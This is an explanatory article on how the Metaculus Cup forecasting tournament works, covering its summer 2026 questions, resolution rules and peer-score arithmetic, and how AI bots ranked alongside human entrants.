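# How the Metaculus Cup works and how AI bots competed in it

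## What the Metaculus Cup is and how a season runs

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting tournament that Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, holds three times a year. Entrants put probabilities on questions about current events and earn points for being more accurate than the others who answered. The summer 2026 season ended in September 2026. People entered it, and so did bots, which are accounts whose forecasts an AI program makes and submits. Metaculus ranked them all in a single table. On 20 August, with the season still running, three bots and two people held the first five places, as the table in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows. (Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that had a bot of its own in the Cup.)

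Because the Cup ranks people and bots in the same table, writers on AI now cite it when they argue about whether machines can forecast as well as people. In November, Alexander (2026) cited it in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as an example of a contest where AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". Whether a table like this can support that claim depends a good deal on who the entrants are and what they do.

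### Forecasting with a probability

A forecast in the Cup is one or more numbers attached to a precisely worded question. The beginner's guide from Metaculus replaces the vague remark "There's a big risk of recession sometime soon" with a 60% chance that the US enters a recession in the next 12 months. Because the new version gives an event, a deadline and a probability instead of an undefined "big" and "soon", anyone can compare it with what happened after a year.

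That comparison reveals little when there is only one forecast. Suppose the year passes without a recession. The forecaster gave that outcome a 40% chance, and outcomes with a 40% chance happen often. Strictly, a single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, so the guide is imprecise when it talks about finding out whether the forecaster was right or wrong. Any forecast in between has to be judged together with many others. If someone says 60% on a hundred unrelated questions and about sixty of the events happen, the 60% was a fair description of what that person knew. If only thirty happen, the forecaster was much too confident. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is usually called calibration.

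Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful, though. On a list of questions where half the events happen, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about which events will happen. A good forecaster also has to move away from 50%, in the right direction, as far as the evidence allows. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, shows how far people manage to move, using the index of a research project called ForecastBench. A perfect forecaster would score 100 on it, and someone who answers 50% to everything would score 50. Ordinary people average 62.8. The typical superforecaster, a person whose past results mark them out as among the most accurate, scores 68.9. Harford explains that someone would get that score by giving 68.9% to each event on one list, all of which happen, and 31.1% to each event on another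 list, none of which do. So even superforecasters are far from perfect, and they are only about six points ahead of ordinary people. With gaps that small, a few lucky or unlucky questions can easily hide who is better.

The Metaculus Cup gives entrants the same questions and scores them relative to one another. The share of questions each entrant gets right isn't enough to compare forecasters because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, it depends entirely on how hard the questions are. A perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, for example, shows no forecasting skill.

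### Metaculus, its crowd and its experts

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one. Its site hosts questions on politics, economics, technology and other topics all year. The Cup is a small part of that, with about fifty questions a season.

Metaculus combines individual forecasts into one, called the Community Prediction. For a yes-or-no question, this is a median, the middle value when the forecasts are sorted. If five people forecast 10%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 90%, the median is 25%, while the 90% forecast pulls the average up to 37%. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so a forecast entered two months ago and never updated counts for less than one from this morning.

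Opinions differ on how good this crowd is. Entropic Thoughts' *Retrospective*, a blogger's account of a 2023 season, rates it level with a superforecaster, which would make it very hard for any one entrant to beat. But the results that Astral Codex Ten reprinted in July 2026 place Metaculus's own selected experts well above the Community Prediction. The crowd seems to be a strong opponent that a small number of people can beat with some regularity. In summer 2026 Metaculus ran a side contest between the Community Prediction and a guest forecaster, the journalist Dylan Matthews.

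The word "superforecaster" comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Harford, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about almost everything, so he began collecting their checkable predictions to compare with what happened. His 2005 book reported that the specialists did barely better than chance. Ten years later, Tetlock and Dan Gardner described a select group of people who were skilled at forecasting and called them superforecasters. Tetlock's work also helped create today's habit of making testable predictions in public.

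Metaculus gives the title "Pro Forecaster" to forecasters with strong records, whom it pays for some of their work. Many would reasonably count as superforecasters, but the two labels have different origins, and a person can hold one without the other. Pro Forecasters matter here mainly as a benchmark outside the Cup. According to *FutureEval*, Metaculus' description of its programme for measuring AI forecasting, they answer a subset of the questions in a separate tournament for bots, so that the bots can be compared with a high human standard. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this team had ten members in summer 2026. The Cup has no such team, and its human competitors are whoever chooses to enter.

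Some bots belong to companies that sell forecasts, such as Preseen and Mantic, and Metaculus runs others to see how a well-known language model does with simple instructions. An account counts as a bot if a program produces and enters its forecasts. A person who asks a chatbot for background reading and then types in a number is still a human entrant. De Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use AI in that way, so the human results in the table include some AI-assisted forecasts.

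### From the Quarterly Cup to three seasons a year

Metaculus used to run a three-month Quarterly Cup, with questions that would resolve within that time, a few of them within days. After surveying its users, the company relaunched the series in 2025 as the Metaculus Cup. It announced three four-month seasons a year (spring, summer and fall), with new questions every Monday and a larger prize pool of $5,000. According to Metaculus, the fall 2026 season opened on 28 August, as the summer season was finishing, and runs to 1 January 2027. The company also runs a separate $50,000 tournament, only for bots, on the same calendar.

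Participation has grown under the new format, but nearly all of the increase came from people who skipped at least a quarter of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses, reports 551 participants in the summer 2025 Cup, 539 in the fall and 1,130 in spring 2026. The number who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions was 51, 42 and 54 in those seasons.

The same pattern appeared before the Cup, in the 2023 season that Entropic Thoughts describes. More than 800 people took part, but by the blogger's count only 78 answered at least a quarter of the questions. The blogger finished in the top 50 overall, but noted that anyone who kept answering would beat 700-odd people "just by showing up". Among the 78, the blogger placed 35th. A rank "out of 1,130" should likewise be judged against the number of entrants who answered regularly, whether a bot or a person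 earned it.

Most of the entrants are also amateurs. Ben Wilson, a Metaculus engineer who compares AI and human forecasters, said so in a 2025 press report excerpted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). The entrants are hardly there for the money, with $5,000 to share among hundreds of people. Metaculus pitches the Cup to newcomers as an introduction with quick feedback, and to veterans as a place to show what they can do. The blogger's reasons were close to those Metaculus gives newcomers. Questions that settle within weeks gave "a chance to fairly evaluate my forecasting abilities", and the blogger found the exercise interesting, humbling and a lot of fun.

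### An entrant's season

An entrant creates an account, opens the list of questions and picks one. One example is a question Metaculus opened about the Cup itself, "Will the Community beat Dylan Matthews in the Metaculus Cup Summer 2026?" Soon after it opened, its page showed 19 forecasters and seven comments. Under the question was a list of considerations, including that Matthews had played in forecasting tournaments before but never in the Cup. According to a note on the page, the Community Prediction would not appear until the following week. This delay prevents entrants from copying the crowd for the first few days and gives them a record of forecasts that are entirely their own.

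Then the Community Prediction appears, and the entrant can see whether other people's forecasts differ from their own. Metaculus advises people to read the comments and to come back when there is news, which can change a forecast sharply. In June 2026, the forecast on a Metaculus question about whether Pope Leo XIV would visit a country other than Spain before September stood at 97%, up 85 points in a week, though it came from only four forecasters. Anyone who had entered a low number and not come back to update it would have been left with an outdated forecast. A bot can keep checking for news, and de Neufville mentions that Preseen's bot monitored Vatican newsletters for a Cup question about the Pope's travel.

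Finally, the question closes. Once the outcome is known, Metaculus officially settles the question, which it calls resolution, and adds the entrant's points to the leaderboard.

The blog Entropic Thoughts gives a frank account of competing over a whole season. On a question about the Tour de France, other entrants discussed individual cyclists and the shape of the course. The blogger instead treated every rider as a random walk, a quantity that changes by a chance amount at each step, and worked out how often the rider with the biggest gain on the ninth stage would also be furthest ahead overall. The model gave 13%, compared with the community's 30%, and the forecast earned one of the best scores in the account. On the few questions where the blogger built a model of this kind, the forecast never did worse than the community's. When the blogger had to rely on gut feeling, the average score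 was below the community's.

The worst loss the blogger describes came from LK-99, a material that some researchers announced in 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor. The blogger gave only a 9% chance that someone would quickly attempt a replication, and someone did. The lesson in the post is that one attempt is enough. If thirty laboratories each independently had a 5% chance of trying in time, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. An entrant who bases the forecast on how slow a typical laboratory is will therefore make it far too low.

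The blogger also lost points for less technical reasons. He or she firmly believed that big strikes always seem about to happen but never do, and lost points when American car workers went on strike. On a question about the strength of the cyclone season, the blogger mistakenly relied on historical averages and ignored freely available expert forecasts, which turned out to be very accurate.

The blogger tracked their Brier score, a measure of error on which 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25. For forecasts made before the Community Prediction was visible, the score fell from 0.23 in the first third of the season to 0.15 in the rest. The drop looks like learning, but it could also have been luck or a run of easier questions, and the blogger could not tell which from three months of forecasts.

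## How the questions of summer 2026 were set and settled

Metaculus chooses the questions for the Cup, but anyone can write one with the help of a guide on the site and submit it. Metaculus gives medals for questions that draw many forecasters, so writers have a reason to pick subjects that people already follow in the news.

Wording a question is harder than choosing its subject. The wording has to specify what counts as the event, the deadline, and the source Metaculus will use for the answer. A small ambiguity can change a forecast a lot. Astral Codex Ten describes a human superforecaster who was asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. She gave 5% to 10%, depending on whether "the rate of colds" meant the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year. If everyone went from four colds a year to two, the total would halve, but the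 number of people who catch at least one would stay the same.

### From Friday to Monday

Metaculus previews each Monday's new questions before the weekend. Under the 2025 timetable, it would list an average of four as "Upcoming" each Friday at 17:00 UTC. Entrants can use the weekend to research the subjects and complain about the wording. This is the best time to fix a question because nobody has forecast on it yet. Metaculus can also add questions midweek when there is breaking news.

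Questions still came out weekly in 2026, though there were probably fewer of them. Four a week over a season of about 17 weeks would make 68, but Astral Codex Ten puts a season at about fifty, or about three a week. Part of the difference may be that fewer questions are added near the end of a season, when they would have little time to resolve. For fall 2026, Metaculus promises a "fresh batch" every week but gives no number. On 8 September, after that season's first two Mondays, its list had five questions.

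### What an entrant submits

Metaculus questions come in a few forms. Forecasters give a single probability on a yes-or-no question. On a question with several options, they give a probability for each, and these must add up to 100%.

In June 2026, for example, the front page of Metaculus had a question on the number of major Atlantic hurricanes "before Sept 26". The crowd gave 39.9% to none, 39.4% to one, 14.3% to two and 5.3% to three. According to a note under the question, the average for the previous ten years was one. For that average, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events, gives 37% for none, 37% for one, 18% for two and 6% for three. The crowd's forecast was therefore very close to the historical record, with slightly less weight on two or more. According to another note on the page, El Niño suppresses hurricanes, which would justify that difference.

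The title of this question is also ambiguous. "Before Sept 26" can mean before 26 September or before September 2026, and the busiest weeks of the hurricane season fall between those dates. The ten-year average on the page covers hurricanes before September, which suggests the earlier deadline. An entrant who read only the title could easily have included an extra three and a half weeks in their forecast.

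On a question with a numerical answer, the entrant submits a curve that spreads 100% probability over the possible values. The site showed a crowd estimate of $168 for the price of SpaceX shares at the end of August, but that figure is only the middle of the combined curve. Two people can centre their curves on $168 while one expects a price within $10 of it and the other would hardly be surprised by a price of $100. When a question allows only whole numbers, the curve becomes a row of separate bars.

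Date questions work the same way, with the curve covering a range of dates. In November, the combined curve of 45 Metaculus forecasters for Anthropic's stock market listing had its middle at 21 November 2026. A question writer can also put several dates in one question and collect a forecast for each.

### Closing, resolution and annulment

After a question closes, nobody can enter or change a forecast. Metaculus warned in 2025 that questions would "frequently close early", although some might stay open for the whole season. The question on whether the Community Prediction would beat Dylan Matthews, for example, depended on the final scores.

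If a question asks "Will this happen before September?" and the event happens in June, Metaculus can resolve it as Yes in June. If the event doesn't happen, nobody can be sure of a No until the end of August. A table from before that deadline, such as the one of 20 August, therefore includes the early Yes answers to such questions but few of the Nos.

The answer to a question can also become known while the question is still open. Suppose a minister resigns on a Tuesday and Metaculus doesn't resolve the question until Friday. Anyone who entered 99% on Wednesday was reporting the news, and it would be unfair to reward that as a forecast. Metaculus can move the closing time back to before the answer was known. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which compares expert, crowd and AI forecasts about American politics, separates the date of the real-world event and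 any retroactive closing date from the date Metaculus recorded the outcome.

Sometimes a question can't be settled as written, because the source it names has stopped publishing or because something unforeseen has happened that fits neither answer. Metaculus can then annul the question, and nobody gains or loses points on it. This is fair in one sense, but it also means good forecasts earn nothing, and each annulled question matters because a season has so few.

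Astral Codex Ten complains that people on prediction markets, where traders bet money on outcomes, exploit rules that don't match the common-sense meaning of a question. The Cup has far less money at stake, but on any site, a forecaster who reads the rules closely has an advantage over one who reads only the title.

### The Ethiopian election

The summer Cup covered a wide range of news. Besides the question about the Pope's travel, de Neufville mentions one that depended on Ethiopian election results. The Metaculus front page in June had many others that would have suited the Cup, on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a trade agreement between the US and India, and whether July would be the warmest on record. None was marked as a Cup question, and their deadlines at the end of July or August don't show whether they were in the Cup, because the separate tournament for bots runs on the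 same calendar.

The Ethiopian question was very probably Metaculus' *What percentage of seats will Prosperity win*, which drew 101 forecasters and concerned the 2026 general election. Prosperity is Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed's party. According to DW's *Ethiopia elections 2026* (2026), it had held 457 of parliament's 547 seats (84%) since 2021. DW expected it to dominate again, and an entrant could start from 84% and adjust up or down.

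But one of the news reports listed under the question said that 46 constituencies in the Amhara and Tigray regions would not hold elections. Each had one seat, which left 501 seats to win. If Prosperity had won all of them, it would have held only 92% of the full parliament. If "percentage of seats" meant contested seats, the same result would have been 100%. An entrant had to find out which total the rules used to make a meaningful forecast.

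Metaculus tagged the report on the missing constituencies as a reason to forecast a lower percentage, which makes sense only if the percentage is based on a total that includes the empty seats. It put the same tag on a report that the election would be one of the "least competitive", which is odd because a weak opposition should raise the ruling party's share. Entrants would have done better to read the reports than to follow the tags.

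Ethiopia voted on 1 June, and the election board announced the results on 21 June. Oelofse (2026), in *Ruling party in Ethiopia secures 90% of seats in parliament*, reported a landslide. If the 90% refers to all 547 seats in parliament, Prosperity won about 492, or 98% of the 501 contested. If it refers only to the contested seats, the party won about 451, which is 82% of parliament and slightly fewer seats than before. A forecast curve centred on one of these results would have scored badly if the other was correct.

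### The Pope's travel

The papal question shows how much a deadline can matter. In June, forecasters gave a 97% chance that the pope would visit a country other than Spain before September, but only four people had made forecasts, compared with 101 on the Ethiopia question. The papal question may have been new, or it may not have been the Cup question that de Neufville had in mind.

The Pope's trip to Spain was clearly excluded. Reuters' *Pope Leo to meet Catholic abuse survivors on Spain trip, Vatican says* (2026) gives its dates as 6 to 12 June. On 7 August, Barry's *Pope Leo to meet with clergy abuse survivors during upcoming trip* (2026) reported that he would visit France for four days in September, which was too late to count. On these two trips alone, the answer was No. A forecast of 97% based on the French trip would have been badly wrong, even though the Pope did plan to go.

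The 97% forecast may instead have been based on counting visits to Italy. The Pope lives in Vatican City, a separate state, so a day in any Italian town is strictly a visit to another country, though few people would think of Italy when they read the question's title. If the rules counted such visits, 97% was reasonable and perhaps too low. If they counted only trips outside Italy, it was hard to defend unless a third trip was scheduled.

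### Counting deaths in an outbreak

Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, and Metaculus had several questions about it. One that has resolved is *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026). Bundibugyo is the species of the virus. The question is labelled as part of MiniBench, a series of short contests for bots, so it isn't a Cup question. It is still a good example of the type, because its full title limits the count to deaths in Ituri Province, as reported by Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, by 31 May.

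Under those limits, deaths in a neighbouring province don't count, and neither does a death on 30 May that the agency reports in June. "Attributed to" is looser than "confirmed by a laboratory", so the total might include suspected cases. Entrants had to forecast both the disease and how quickly and in what way people would report it.

The crowd's estimate was 187 and the answer was 301. A forecaster could have understood the outbreak quite well and still been that far off, because epidemics can grow so fast that a short delay makes a large difference. If deaths were doubling every week, a count of 187 would reach 301 in less than five days.

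Longer-range forecasts did worse. On a related question about confirmed cases, nine forecasters had a combined estimate of 1,442 for 1 September and 3,680 for the end of the outbreak. ECDC's *Ebola disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda* (2026), from the EU's disease-control agency, gives 6,250 confirmed cases in the Congo alone in data up to 1 September. That is more than four times the estimate for that date and already above the estimate for the end of the outbreak. Because only nine people took part, this is weak evidence of how well a larger group would have done.

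The ECDC figures also show why a question needs to specify whether its date refers to publication or to the data. The total published on 1 September, with data up to 31 August, was 6,186. The total published the next day, with data up to 1 September, was 6,250. "Cases as of 1 September" could mean either. The difference here is 1%, which could still decide a yes-or-no question with a threshold between the two totals. Early in an outbreak, the difference would be much larger.

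### Restrictions on data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, became a political issue in many American states in 2026. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research group in New York, counted 14 states that, as of June, had considered or were considering a moratorium, a temporary halt to construction. Forecasters on several sites tried to predict what would follow, and two markets outside the Cup show how much the rules can vary between questions that sound the same.

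For Kalshi's prediction market on data center moratoriums to resolve Yes, a moratorium, pause or ban had to cover a whole state and become law before 1 January 2027. Coinrithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* (2026) showed that market at 54% in June. A market on Polymarket, a rival site, stood at about 92% in May. Under its rules, a signed bill was enough, even if the moratorium took effect later or a judge blocked it. The explanation beside the price also cited blocks in 78 jurisdictions and hundreds of local bills. Local blocks are only indirect evidence for Kalshi's question, which requires a statewide measure.

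Wording alone can't explain the 38-point gap. The Kalshi market had only about $30 in it, so its price may have reflected the opinion of one or two people. In July, Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) reported the first statewide moratorium, but someone still had to check what form it took. A governor's order could stop construction as effectively as a statute, but it might not count as having "become law".

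In November, after the summer Cup had ended, Metaculus asked a narrower question about whether Loudoun County, Virginia, would pause final approvals for new data centres and substations before 16 December. Eighty-seven forecasters put the probability at 66%. The word "final" matters because if the county stopped accepting new applications but kept approving those already in progress, the answer would probably still be No, even though many residents would call it a pause.

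### How a deadline changes the forecast

If an event could happen at any time but hasn't happened yet, its probability has to fall as the deadline gets closer. Suppose a ceasefire has a 5% chance of being signed in any given week. With twelve weeks left, the chance of at least one signing is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With four weeks left it is 19%, and in the last week it is 5%. The chance falls only because fewer weeks remain. If an entrant submits 46% at the start and never updates it, the forecast will be too high for most of the summer.

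The chance of a papal visit to France before September fell to almost nothing when the Vatican announced the date, rather than drifting down week by week. For a scheduled event like this, an entrant needs to find the schedule, and arithmetic about weekly chances is useless or even misleading.

Many questions combine gradual change with the possibility of a sudden event. In June, forecasters gave a 50% chance that traffic through the Strait of Hormuz would return to normal before September, and the forecast moved 22 points in one day. Clearing mines takes time, which is a reason for the probability to fall steadily as the summer passes, but a political agreement could come at any time. Entrants also have to know what level of traffic the rules count as normal, since the question could resolve No even if traffic recovered to 80% of its old volume and shipping companies considered that a success.

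### What a four-month season leaves out

Every question in the Cup has to settle within about four months, so the tournament suits questions about elections, prices, official counts and announced trips. It can't test whether forecasters who are good at those are also good at predicting how a country will change over twenty years. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about superforecasters in general, who have a long record on questions such as who will win the next election, but much less of one on slow changes to a whole society.

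Agreement between forecasters can't fill that gap. On the question about colds, two companies' AI forecasters gave 7% and 8.8%, and the human superforecaster's range included both. That is a reason to trust the AIs if one already trusts the human. But all of them may be relying on the same history of failed cold vaccines, and nobody will know before 2040 whether that history was a good guide.

Short deadlines also favour people who expect little to change, because in any given summer most governments survive and most treaties don't get signed. An entrant can do well by knowing how often such changes happen and watching the news for exceptions. Many commentators lack this skill, but it is different from recognising early that an unusual change is under way.

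De Neufville's more practical complaint is that a probability alone is of little use to someone making a decision, who also needs to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it less so. The Cup scores only the numbers, so a lucky guess gets the same points as an identical forecast backed by a good explanation.

Alexander puts conditional forecasts at the top of a list of things that still need testing. An example is a forecast of how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, there is nothing to score. If they win, only half of the forecast can be checked, because nobody can see what the market would have done under the Republicans.

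## How forecasts were turned into points

After a question resolves, Metaculus compares each entrant's forecasts with everyone else's and converts the difference into points. Its *Scores FAQ* explains the method, which starts from the logarithm of a probability. Prizes follow Metaculus' standard tournament rules unless a contest's own page sets different ones.

### The logarithmic score

If a forecast's score were simply the probability it gave to what happened, forecasters could score better by exaggerating. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% would get 0.8 points if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't. Metaculus illustrates the problem with the roll of a die. The chance of a six is about 17%. A forecaster who says so averages 0.72 points per roll, while one who says 5% averages 0.80 and one who says 0% averages 0.83.

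Metaculus therefore takes the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability. The logarithm of 100% is 0, and it drops ever faster as the probability shrinks: −0.22 for 80%, −1.61 for 20% and −4.61 for 1%. With the same die, the honest 17% now averages −0.45, which beats −0.54 for 5% and −0.50 for 30%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe.

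A little calculus shows why the logarithm has this property. If someone believes that an event has probability p and reports q, their expected score is p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q). As q rises, the first term increases at the rate p/q and the second decreases at the rate (1 − p)/(1 − q). These rates are equal only when q = p, and moving q toward p from either side raises the expected score.

Here is what a forecaster who believes 80% can expect from four different reports, with the scores multiplied by 100:

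| Report | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −35.7 | −120.4 | −52.6 |
| 80% | −22.3 | −160.9 | −50.0 |
| 90% | −10.5 | −230.3 | −54.5 |
| 99% | −1.0 | −460.5 | −92.9 |

Exaggerating a probability slightly loses few points on average, but exaggerating it greatly loses many. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 points if the event happens and subtracts 230 if it doesn't. Metaculus accepts yes-or-no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, because anyone who gave 0% to something that then happened would score minus infinity.

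The Brier score, which the blogger at Entropic Thoughts used, is also proper, but it barely distinguishes between these two mistakes. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% has an error of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1% has an error of 0.998. Metaculus chose logarithms because it wants good forecasts of unlikely but important events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a lot.

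### Comparing entrants on the same question

A log score, like the share of correct answers, depends on how hard the question is. Metaculus therefore uses the peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others who answered the same question:

Peer score = 100 × (ln of your probability for what happened − the average ln of the others' probabilities for it)

Suppose three entrants, A, B and C, give an event 80%, 60% and 40%. If it happens, their logarithms are −0.223, −0.511 and −0.916. The average for B and C is −0.714, so A gets 100 × (−0.223 + 0.714), or +49.0. If the event doesn't happen, the relevant probabilities are 20%, 40% and 60%, and the same calculation gives very different results:

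| Entrant | Forecast | Peer score if yes | Peer score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +49.0 | −89.6 |
| B | 60% | +5.9 | +14.4 |
| C | 40% | −54.9 | +75.2 |

Each column sums to zero because every difference between two entrants adds to one score what it subtracts from the other. Points in the Cup therefore measure only relative accuracy, so the most accurate entrant gets a positive score even if everyone forecasts badly.

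A can lose more points than A can win because, on a logarithmic scale, A's 20% for "no" is further from the others' forecasts than A's 80% for "yes". If 80% is the correct probability, A's expected score is still positive, at 0.8 × 49.0 − 0.2 × 89.6 = +21.3. Exaggerating to 90% would reduce it to +16.9.

A still has an incentive to be honest when scored against others, because A's report doesn't affect the average that Metaculus subtracts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea to a payment rule that Kilgour and Gerchak published in 2004, under which a forecaster receives their own proper score minus the average of everyone else's.

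The most an entrant can gain or lose on a yes-or-no question is 691 points, which happens when one entrant says 99.9% and all the others say 0.1%. Questions with several options have the same limit, and only the probability given to the option that happened affects the score. For example, two entrants who both gave 40% to the option "one hurricane" get the same score if that option happens, however they divided the other 60%.

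### Numeric questions

Metaculus scores a numeric forecast by the height of its curve at the correct value. An April 2024 version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the same peer formula as for yes-or-no questions, with heights in place of probabilities. Metaculus keeps the heights between 0.01 and about 35, so the formula would allow scores of up to 100 × ln(35 ÷ 0.01), or 816, but the published limit for numeric questions is ±408. Metaculus apparently halves the result, as it does in another of its scores to keep numeric and yes-or-no questions on about the same scale.

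In an example from Metaculus (2022), three people forecast next year's GDP, and the answer turns out to be 2. The first forecaster's curve is centred on 1.4 and has a height of 0.18 at the answer. The second's is wide and centred on 2.5, with a height of 0.36 there. The third's is narrow and centred on 2.4, with a height of only 0.09. With today's formula and the halving, they would score 0, +52 and −52 respectively. The third forecaster's central estimate was closer than the second's, but the third came last because they had almost ruled out the right answer.

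Metaculus also considered scores that give credit for being close. It surveyed its users, who were fairly evenly split, and kept the existing method. Many people found it odd to get no credit for being close, but many also found the alternative hard to understand when a forecast curve had two peaks.

A forecast with two peaks can be sensible when a question is ambiguous. On the Ethiopian election, an entrant who couldn't tell whether the rules counted the empty seats could have put half the probability on each reading. The curve would be half as high at the right answer as one placed entirely on the correct reading, so it would score 100 × ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 35 points, lower. Putting everything on the wrong reading could lose several times as many points.

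Scoring by height also gave bots an advantage that had nothing to do with forecasting. Metaculus sometimes used a continuous curve for questions whose answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Some bot makers submitted curves with a thin spike at each whole number and almost nothing in between, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". If the spikes take up a tenth of the range, they can be ten times as high as an ordinary curve, which is worth up to 115 points after the halving. A program can send such a curve directly to the site, while a person has to shape it by hand. When Metaculus notices the problem, it converts the question to a form with one bar per whole number, where spikes don't help.

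### How time enters the score

A Cup question can be open for weeks, and entrants join late, change their forecasts or withdraw. Metaculus therefore calculates the peer score for every moment and averages it from the opening to the scheduled close, so a forecast that stands for a day has 24 times the weight of one that stands for an hour.

Suppose A joins halfway through the question, and the event happens. In the first half only B and C have forecasts, and they score +40.5 and −40.5 against each other. In the second half all three have the scores from the table. The averages are:

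| Entrant | First half | Second half | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +49.0 | +24.5 |
| B | +40.5 | +5.9 | +23.2 |
| C | −40.5 | −54.9 | −47.7 |

A has the best forecast but loses half the points by arriving late. A has a forecast standing for 50% of the time the question is open, a share Metaculus calls "coverage". B gains 17 points with the same forecast as before because A, the strongest competitor, has no forecast standing for the other half.

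Joining late also halves the points lost on a bad forecast. If the event doesn't happen, A loses 44.8 points instead of 89.6. So forecasting early makes sense for entrants who expect to be more accurate than the others, and someone who knows nothing about the subject yet is better off waiting.

Withdrawing a forecast works the same way. In an example on Metaculus's general help page, three people forecast for five days on an event that happens. Alex says 80% throughout, Bailey says 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar says 20% from the second day on. They finish with +96, +10 and −106 points. Bailey earned about eight points a day while all three were forecasting and would have finished with +26 by staying. Alex gains from the withdrawal because the only remaining competitor is Cedar, whose forecast is much less accurate.

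Metaculus averages scores over time to encourage entrants to keep their forecasts current, because it wants to publish forecasts that are accurate every day. The Cup announcement likewise promised a prize for "accuracy and consistency". Some other contests score forecasts from a single moment. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranked entrants on a snapshot of all forecasts taken on 17 January, so changes made later in the year did not count.

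### Questions that end early

If an event happens before the scheduled close, the question resolves early, and Metaculus gives everyone a score of zero for the remaining time. If A, B and C all forecast from the start and the event happens halfway through, their scores are +24.5, +2.9 and −27.5, half of what they would have been. Entrants who were right often find this annoying.

Without the zeros for the time after an early resolution, forecasters could raise their expected scores by giving forecasts they didn't believe. Metaculus in its example asks whether a man called Alex will be fired by the end of the year. He has a 20% chance of being fired at a performance review this week and, if he survives that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. An honest forecaster says 24% this week and 5% from then on. A dishonest one says 99% this week, knowing that only a "yes" can end the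 question early, and then drops to 5%. If Metaculus averaged only over the time before the resolution, the 99% forecast would determine the whole score if Alex was fired this week, but only 1/52 of it otherwise. On a score that compares forecasts with a 50% guess, the dishonest forecaster would expect +68 and the honest one +36. With the zeros, the honest forecaster expects +56 and the dishonest one +48.

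Metaculus can move a closing date back to shorten the period it averages over only when the answer doesn't depend on the timing of the event. For example, it can do this when the question is which of two candidates a committee will choose and nobody knows the day of the announcement. The answer to "Will this happen before September?" does depend on timing, so the lost weeks stay in the average.

Questions that resolve "yes" early therefore add fewer points to a mid-season table than one might expect from how many there are. If an event happens in the first week of a twelve-week question, even the best forecaster gets about a twelfth of the points that the same lead over other forecasters would have earned over the full period.

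### From questions to a season total

An entrant's total for the season is the sum of their peer scores, and a question they didn't forecast adds 0. Metaculus can reduce the weight of questions that are likely to resolve together, such as several about the same outbreak. But all questions in the old Quarterly Cup had full weight, according to Metaculus's analysis of a 2025 bot tournament.

An entrant who skips a question forgoes the points they would have scored on it. Someone who averages 15 points per question would lose about 150 by skipping ten. On 20 August, according to de Neufville's table, the leader had 660.6 points and the entrant in fifth place had 533.0, a gap of about 128, so ten missed questions could easily decide who comes first.

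A forecaster who is worse than average loses fewer points by skipping questions. A newcomer starts at 0, above everyone with a negative total. Answering more questions helped more in the blogger's 2023 season, when Metaculus multiplied a measure of accuracy by coverage and people who answered little ended up near the bottom. Since March 2024, it has helped only those who do better than the others on the questions they answer.

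Ranking by average score would remove the penalty for skipping questions but give luck a bigger role. When Metaculus tried this while designing its site-wide medals, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 answers, and the top places went to people with between 30 and 40. Summing the scores makes it harder to win with a few lucky answers. But a very accurate forecaster who answers half the questions can lose to a moderately good one who answers them all, so the total measures persistence as well as accuracy.

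Metaculus reports that the Community Prediction averages a peer score of 14.8 across the site, which gives a sense of what a good average is. The Community Prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

### Why updating could favour a program

The ceasefire example, with a 5% chance of a signing each week and twelve weeks to go, shows how much updating can improve a score. One entrant starts at 46% and lowers the forecast every week as the deadline approaches. Another starts at 46% and never updates. In a large field, if no ceasefire comes, the first entrant finishes about 28 points ahead. If one does come, the second scores better because its forecast stayed too high. Over all the possible outcomes, the advantage of updating averages between seven and eight points, about half of what the Community Prediction scores on a typical question.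 That advantage comes entirely from repeating one line of arithmetic each week, which a program can do without missing a week.

The number of points a forecaster loses by reacting late to news depends on the length of the delay and how long the question is open. Suppose a question is open for 60 days, news arrives that justifies moving from 50% to 95%, and the event later happens. A forecaster who waits a week to update loses about 7.5 points, while one who waits an hour loses less than a tenth of a point. On a question that is open for only five days, a one-day delay loses 13 points. A bot therefore gains little by being minutes faster than a person who checks every morning, but it gains a lot over someone who checks once a month. If the news settles the question, even a day's lead may earn nothing, because Metaculus can stop the scoring at the time the answer became known.

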